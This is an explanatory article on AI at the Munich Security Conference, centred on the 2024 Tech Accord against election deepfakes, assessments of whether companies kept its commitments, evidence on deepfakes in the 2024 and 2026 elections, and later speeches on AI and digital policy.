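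Pew's international survey shows more clearly how much countries differ on AI. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, report that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while a median of 16% were more excited than concerned. Concern was highest in the US and Italy, at about half of adults, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), and lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%). The MSC's rankings don't show such gaps, because a rank only compares AI with the other risks on the same list. AI is 17th in the G7 and 18th in BICS, but Indians could be much less worried about AI than Americans and still rank it the same.

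## What was agreed and argued about AI at the conference?

The most concrete agreement on AI at the Munich Security Conference was between companies rather than governments. On 16 February 2024, 20 technology companies announced the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the conference. More than 50 countries were due to hold national elections that year. In January, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire had received phone calls that used an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary.

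### What the companies promised

The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Stability AI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, whose tools can produce deepfakes, and Meta, TikTok, Snap, LinkedIn and X, which run platforms where deepfakes spread. Seven more companies signed later, including GitHub, Intuit and LG AI Research, bringing the total to 27. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, noted that the popular image generator Midjourney had not signed. They called X's signature one of the biggest surprises, because Elon Musk had sharply cut its content-moderation teams.

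The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) applies to realistic fakes made with AI, whether recordings, pictures or video. A fake counts if it misleads people about what a candidate, an election official or another important figure in the election looks like, said or did, or if it tells voters the wrong time, place or method for voting. The accord would cover a cloned voice of a candidate confessing to fraud, but not a real clip slowed down without AI to make a candidate sound drunk. It also would not cover a chatbot's written answer with the wrong polling date, because the definition leaves out text. The accord excludes models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

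The companies committed to eight steps "through 2024":

1. Develop technology to reduce the risk, such as watermarks, signed metadata and software that recognises AI-made content.
2. Assess their own models for the risk of election deception.
3. Seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms.
4. Seek to "appropriately address" the content they detect.
5. Share best practices and explore ways to share tools and warning signals.
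6. Tell the public how they deal with such content.
7. Keep consulting civil society groups, academics and other experts.
8. Support efforts to educate the public about deepfakes.

Much of this relies on provenance, a record of where a file came from. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, explained the method in the company's *Meeting the moment* (2024). An image generator attaches signed metadata that shows who made the picture, when, and with which product. Because people can strip metadata, the generator should also embed an invisible watermark, and its developer can store a digital fingerprint of the picture in a database to match against copies. Smith expected well-resourced states to build their own tools, which would add no such marks, so the accord also deals with detection.

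The accord is not binding. The companies signed a "voluntary framework" and promised "reasonable precautions" in line with their own policies. The accord sets no targets or penalties and assigns nobody to check compliance. A company could hardly break a commitment to "seek" to do something unless it did nothing. If two platforms found the same deepfake, and one deleted it while the other only labelled it, both would have kept their promise.

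### The critics and the reply

O'Brien and Swenson called the accord "largely symbolic" and pointed out that the companies had not committed to banning or removing deepfakes. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told them that the language was weaker than one might have expected, though the companies deserved some credit. Others were harsher. Free Press, an American media advocacy group, began the subtitle of its statement *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) with "More Empty Promises". The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable". Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, welcomed the accord but wanted platforms to stop building recommendation systems that put engagement above everything else, a change that would also affect misinformation made without AI.

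Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, replied that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was not meant as a straitjacket. Smith conceded that the industry could not protect elections alone and said it would be wrong to try, since nobody had elected a technology executive to lead a country. He also wanted governments to pass new laws. According to the Munich Security Conference, Věra Jourová of the European Commission said at the launch that she would support voluntary action but also "insist on full compliance with all the laws".

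The best defence of the companies' commitments came from outside the industry. *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, accepts that the commitments were vague and unenforceable but treats those criticisms as beside the point. Nobody knew how to solve the problem completely, and even perfect mandatory rules would have come too late for the 2024 elections. That is a good reason not to have waited for a treaty, but it doesn't explain why the companies couldn't agree to report their results in a common format, which would have required no new technology or law.

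### Did the companies keep their promises?

Three months after the launch, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the fullest review, examines three occasions on which companies could report progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update for the accord's website, and a request from the Brennan Center.

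About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half responded on each of the other two occasions. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded every time. On average, the reports addressed about two thirds of the eight commitments. Some answers were specific, such as Google's description of a €25 million contribution to media literacy and fact-checking. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing what they did.

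The review measures what companies reported, which may differ from what they did. The researchers accepted every claim as true, so a good rating doesn't prove that a safeguard worked. Bad ratings are also ambiguous, because 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted no report on that occasion, according to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Some of these companies may have done useful work without reporting it, but outsiders can't tell without an audit or agreed metrics.

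### Did the feared wave of deepfakes come?

Politicians had expected AI disinformation to have dramatic effects. Jourová compared it to an "atomic bomb". Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, feared during a panel at the 2024 conference that people would soon be unable to tell fact from deepfakes, according to GZERO Media's *AI vs. truth* (2024).

Counts of incidents vary with the definition. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from IPIE, a Swiss-based panel of scientists, lists 215 incidents across all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Four fifths of the countries had at least one. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents and foreign actors 20%, while 46% had no known source. The researchers classed 69% as harmful, but they worked from media reports, so this figure reflects how the press portrayed the incidents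 more than how they affected voters. IPIE says the effect on particular elections remains difficult to measure.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines a smaller collection compiled by the magazine *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some of these were satire, and others were campaign material such as a speech translated into a language the candidate didn't speak. For each of the deceptive cases, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or staging, outnumbered AI-generated content seven to one in the American election.

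These collections miss deepfakes that nobody reported, and they give a video with a hundred viewers the same weight as one with ten million. But evidence from the platforms supports the same conclusion. According to *Not the AI election* (Tuquero, 2024), Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Tuquero found that the main falsehoods of the American campaign spread through text posts, out-of-context pictures and speeches by famous people.

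Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler similarly called AI's impact on elections up to September 2024 "negligible" in "AI-pocalypse Now?", their paper for the Munich Security Conference that October. Their most worrying case was a fake recording, released days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a liberal party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party lost unexpectedly, but nobody knows whether the recording was the reason. Carr and Köhler compared election results with earlier polls and, in general, saw no clear sign that AI had swung an election. That method would catch a large shift but could miss a small one in a close race.

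### Did the accord have anything to do with it?

Carr and Köhler give four reasons why AI disinformation had little effect. Governments and companies had taken precautions, campaigns feared for their reputations, most voters had firm preferences, and the technology still had weaknesses that made older tricks just as useful. The precautions included the accord and several laws. They describe the companies' efforts as "somewhat piecemeal" but say these have "likely raised the barrier" to effective deception. They cite no evidence for the second claim, and their employer coordinates and supports the accord's signatories.

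Some evidence suggests that company safeguards had an effect. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the American candidates. People whose requests failed may have given up or turned to cheap fakes. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who helped build a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that detection, public awareness and outright bans all mattered.

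But it is hard to credit the accord with these safeguards. OpenAI announced its election rules in January 2024, a month before the launch in Munich, and Meta announced its disclosure rule for political advertisers in November 2023. Midjourney, which never signed, blocked images of Biden and Donald Trump in March 2024. X signed, but from August its users could make realistic pictures of Trump and Kamala Harris with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Voters could therefore infer little about what a company's tools would do from whether it had signed. The accord may have helped companies exchange information about deepfakes, but there is too little public evidence to show that it did.

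### What happened after 2024

The accord's commitments expired at the end of 2024. Just Security saw this as a chance to replace them with something more lasting, since the accord had lacked concrete benchmarks. The Munich Security Conference brought signatories and politicians together in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and held a roundtable for 25 people at its February 2025 conference. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (June 2026), 24 American civil society groups were still asking companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures. They complained that several platforms had since cut back their election programmes and now relied on user-written notes.

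Carr and Köhler had warned that political campaigns might lose their restraint as AI content became normal, and in the 2026 American midterm elections they did. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The true total is probably higher, because the Wesleyan Media Project's researchers find such ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and so miss some (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026).

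Many of the ads fabricate opponents' words or actions. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes one in which the Texas Democrat James Talarico appears to deface a Bible with crayon, and another in which an AI version of Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, boasts about taking money from data centres. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Four states prohibited certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 more required some disclosure, but no federal law specifically addressed them.

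The accord might not have stopped these ads even if the companies had renewed it. The signatories had promised to take care to protect satire and political expression, and a campaign can easily claim that its ads are both. The accord also didn't cover television ads.

The ads don't seem to have worked very well. Republicans suffered heavy losses, and Talarico won his Senate race. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) sums up the general verdict in its headline. The losses alone are weak evidence, because the party might have done even worse without the ads. Still, the deepfakes that critics feared in 2024 appeared two years later, mostly from domestic campaigns, and again had no clear effect on the result.

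The tools remain easy to misuse. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports tests that he and his Brennan Center colleagues ran between February and August 2026 and again in October. All six chatbots in the first part of the study refused to endorse false election claims in text, but every tool in the second part produced convincing false content, such as a picture of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box. Most chatbots also failed to recognise fake images, even ones they had generated, which is a poor result for an industry that had promised to work on provenance and detection.

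Some safeguards improved during the year, while others weakened. ChatGPT had sometimes produced realistic fakes in response to prompts about election fraud, but by October it produced cartoons instead. Google's Gemini had stopped visibly watermarking its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. All three companies had signed the accord. Under voluntary rules, a company can drop a safeguard between elections without having to explain why.

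### 2025: Vance, Europe and a new name for a British institute

In December 2024, after Carr and Köhler had published their paper, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. Intelligence services had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. The judges mentioned the opaque use of digital technologies and AI, but the documents the government released dealt mostly with networks of accounts and paid influencers, not deepfakes.

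JD Vance, the US vice president, used the case in his speech to the conference on 14 February 2025. He said the threat to Europe that worried him most came from within, and accused European leaders of hiding behind "ugly Soviet-era words like misinformation and disinformation". If a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign digital advertising could destroy a democracy, he argued, it hadn't been very strong to begin with. He said little about AI itself. Three days earlier, at the Paris AI summit, he had warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

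Boris Pistorius, Germany's defence minister, answered Vance from the same stage that day. He said Vance had compared conditions in parts of Europe with those in authoritarian states, and called the comparison "not acceptable". Chancellor Olaf Scholz said the next morning that Germany would not let outsiders intervene in its democracy in favour of the far-right AfD.

Vance had reason to doubt the power of disinformation, since Carr and Köhler found that most of it reaches few people, who tend to be committed partisans already. A state can still have good reason to ban secret foreign campaigning that rarely changes a result, just as it bans bribery even when the bribe fails. Annulling an election is much more drastic and needs much stronger evidence.

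Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, made the most specific AI announcement of the 2025 conference, also on 14 February. He renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The British government made this decision independently of the conference.

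### 2026: independence, cyberattacks and drones

Friedrich Merz, Scholz's successor, replied to Vance in his opening speech at the 2026 conference. He said that the culture war of Trump's MAGA movement was not Europe's, and that freedom of speech in Germany ended where words attacked human dignity and the constitution.

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told the conference the next day that Europe had to become more independent in digital technology, as well as in defence, energy and raw materials. The same day, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, named AI among the fields that Americans and Europeans should develop together. These aims are partly compatible, because European companies can work with American ones while Europe builds more data centres of its own. They conflict if the US government uses its companies' position to put pressure on Europe, which has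 few alternatives to American cloud services and AI models.

Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, appealed to allies to cooperate more closely against cyberattacks by hostile states and criminals. He was speaking at the Munich Cyber Security Conference, a separate event just before the main one.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, described how Russia had improved its Shahed attack drones during the war and warned that weapons were evolving faster than the political decisions meant to stop them. He had asked the UN General Assembly in September 2025 for global rules on AI in weapons, but governments did not agree on any in Munich.
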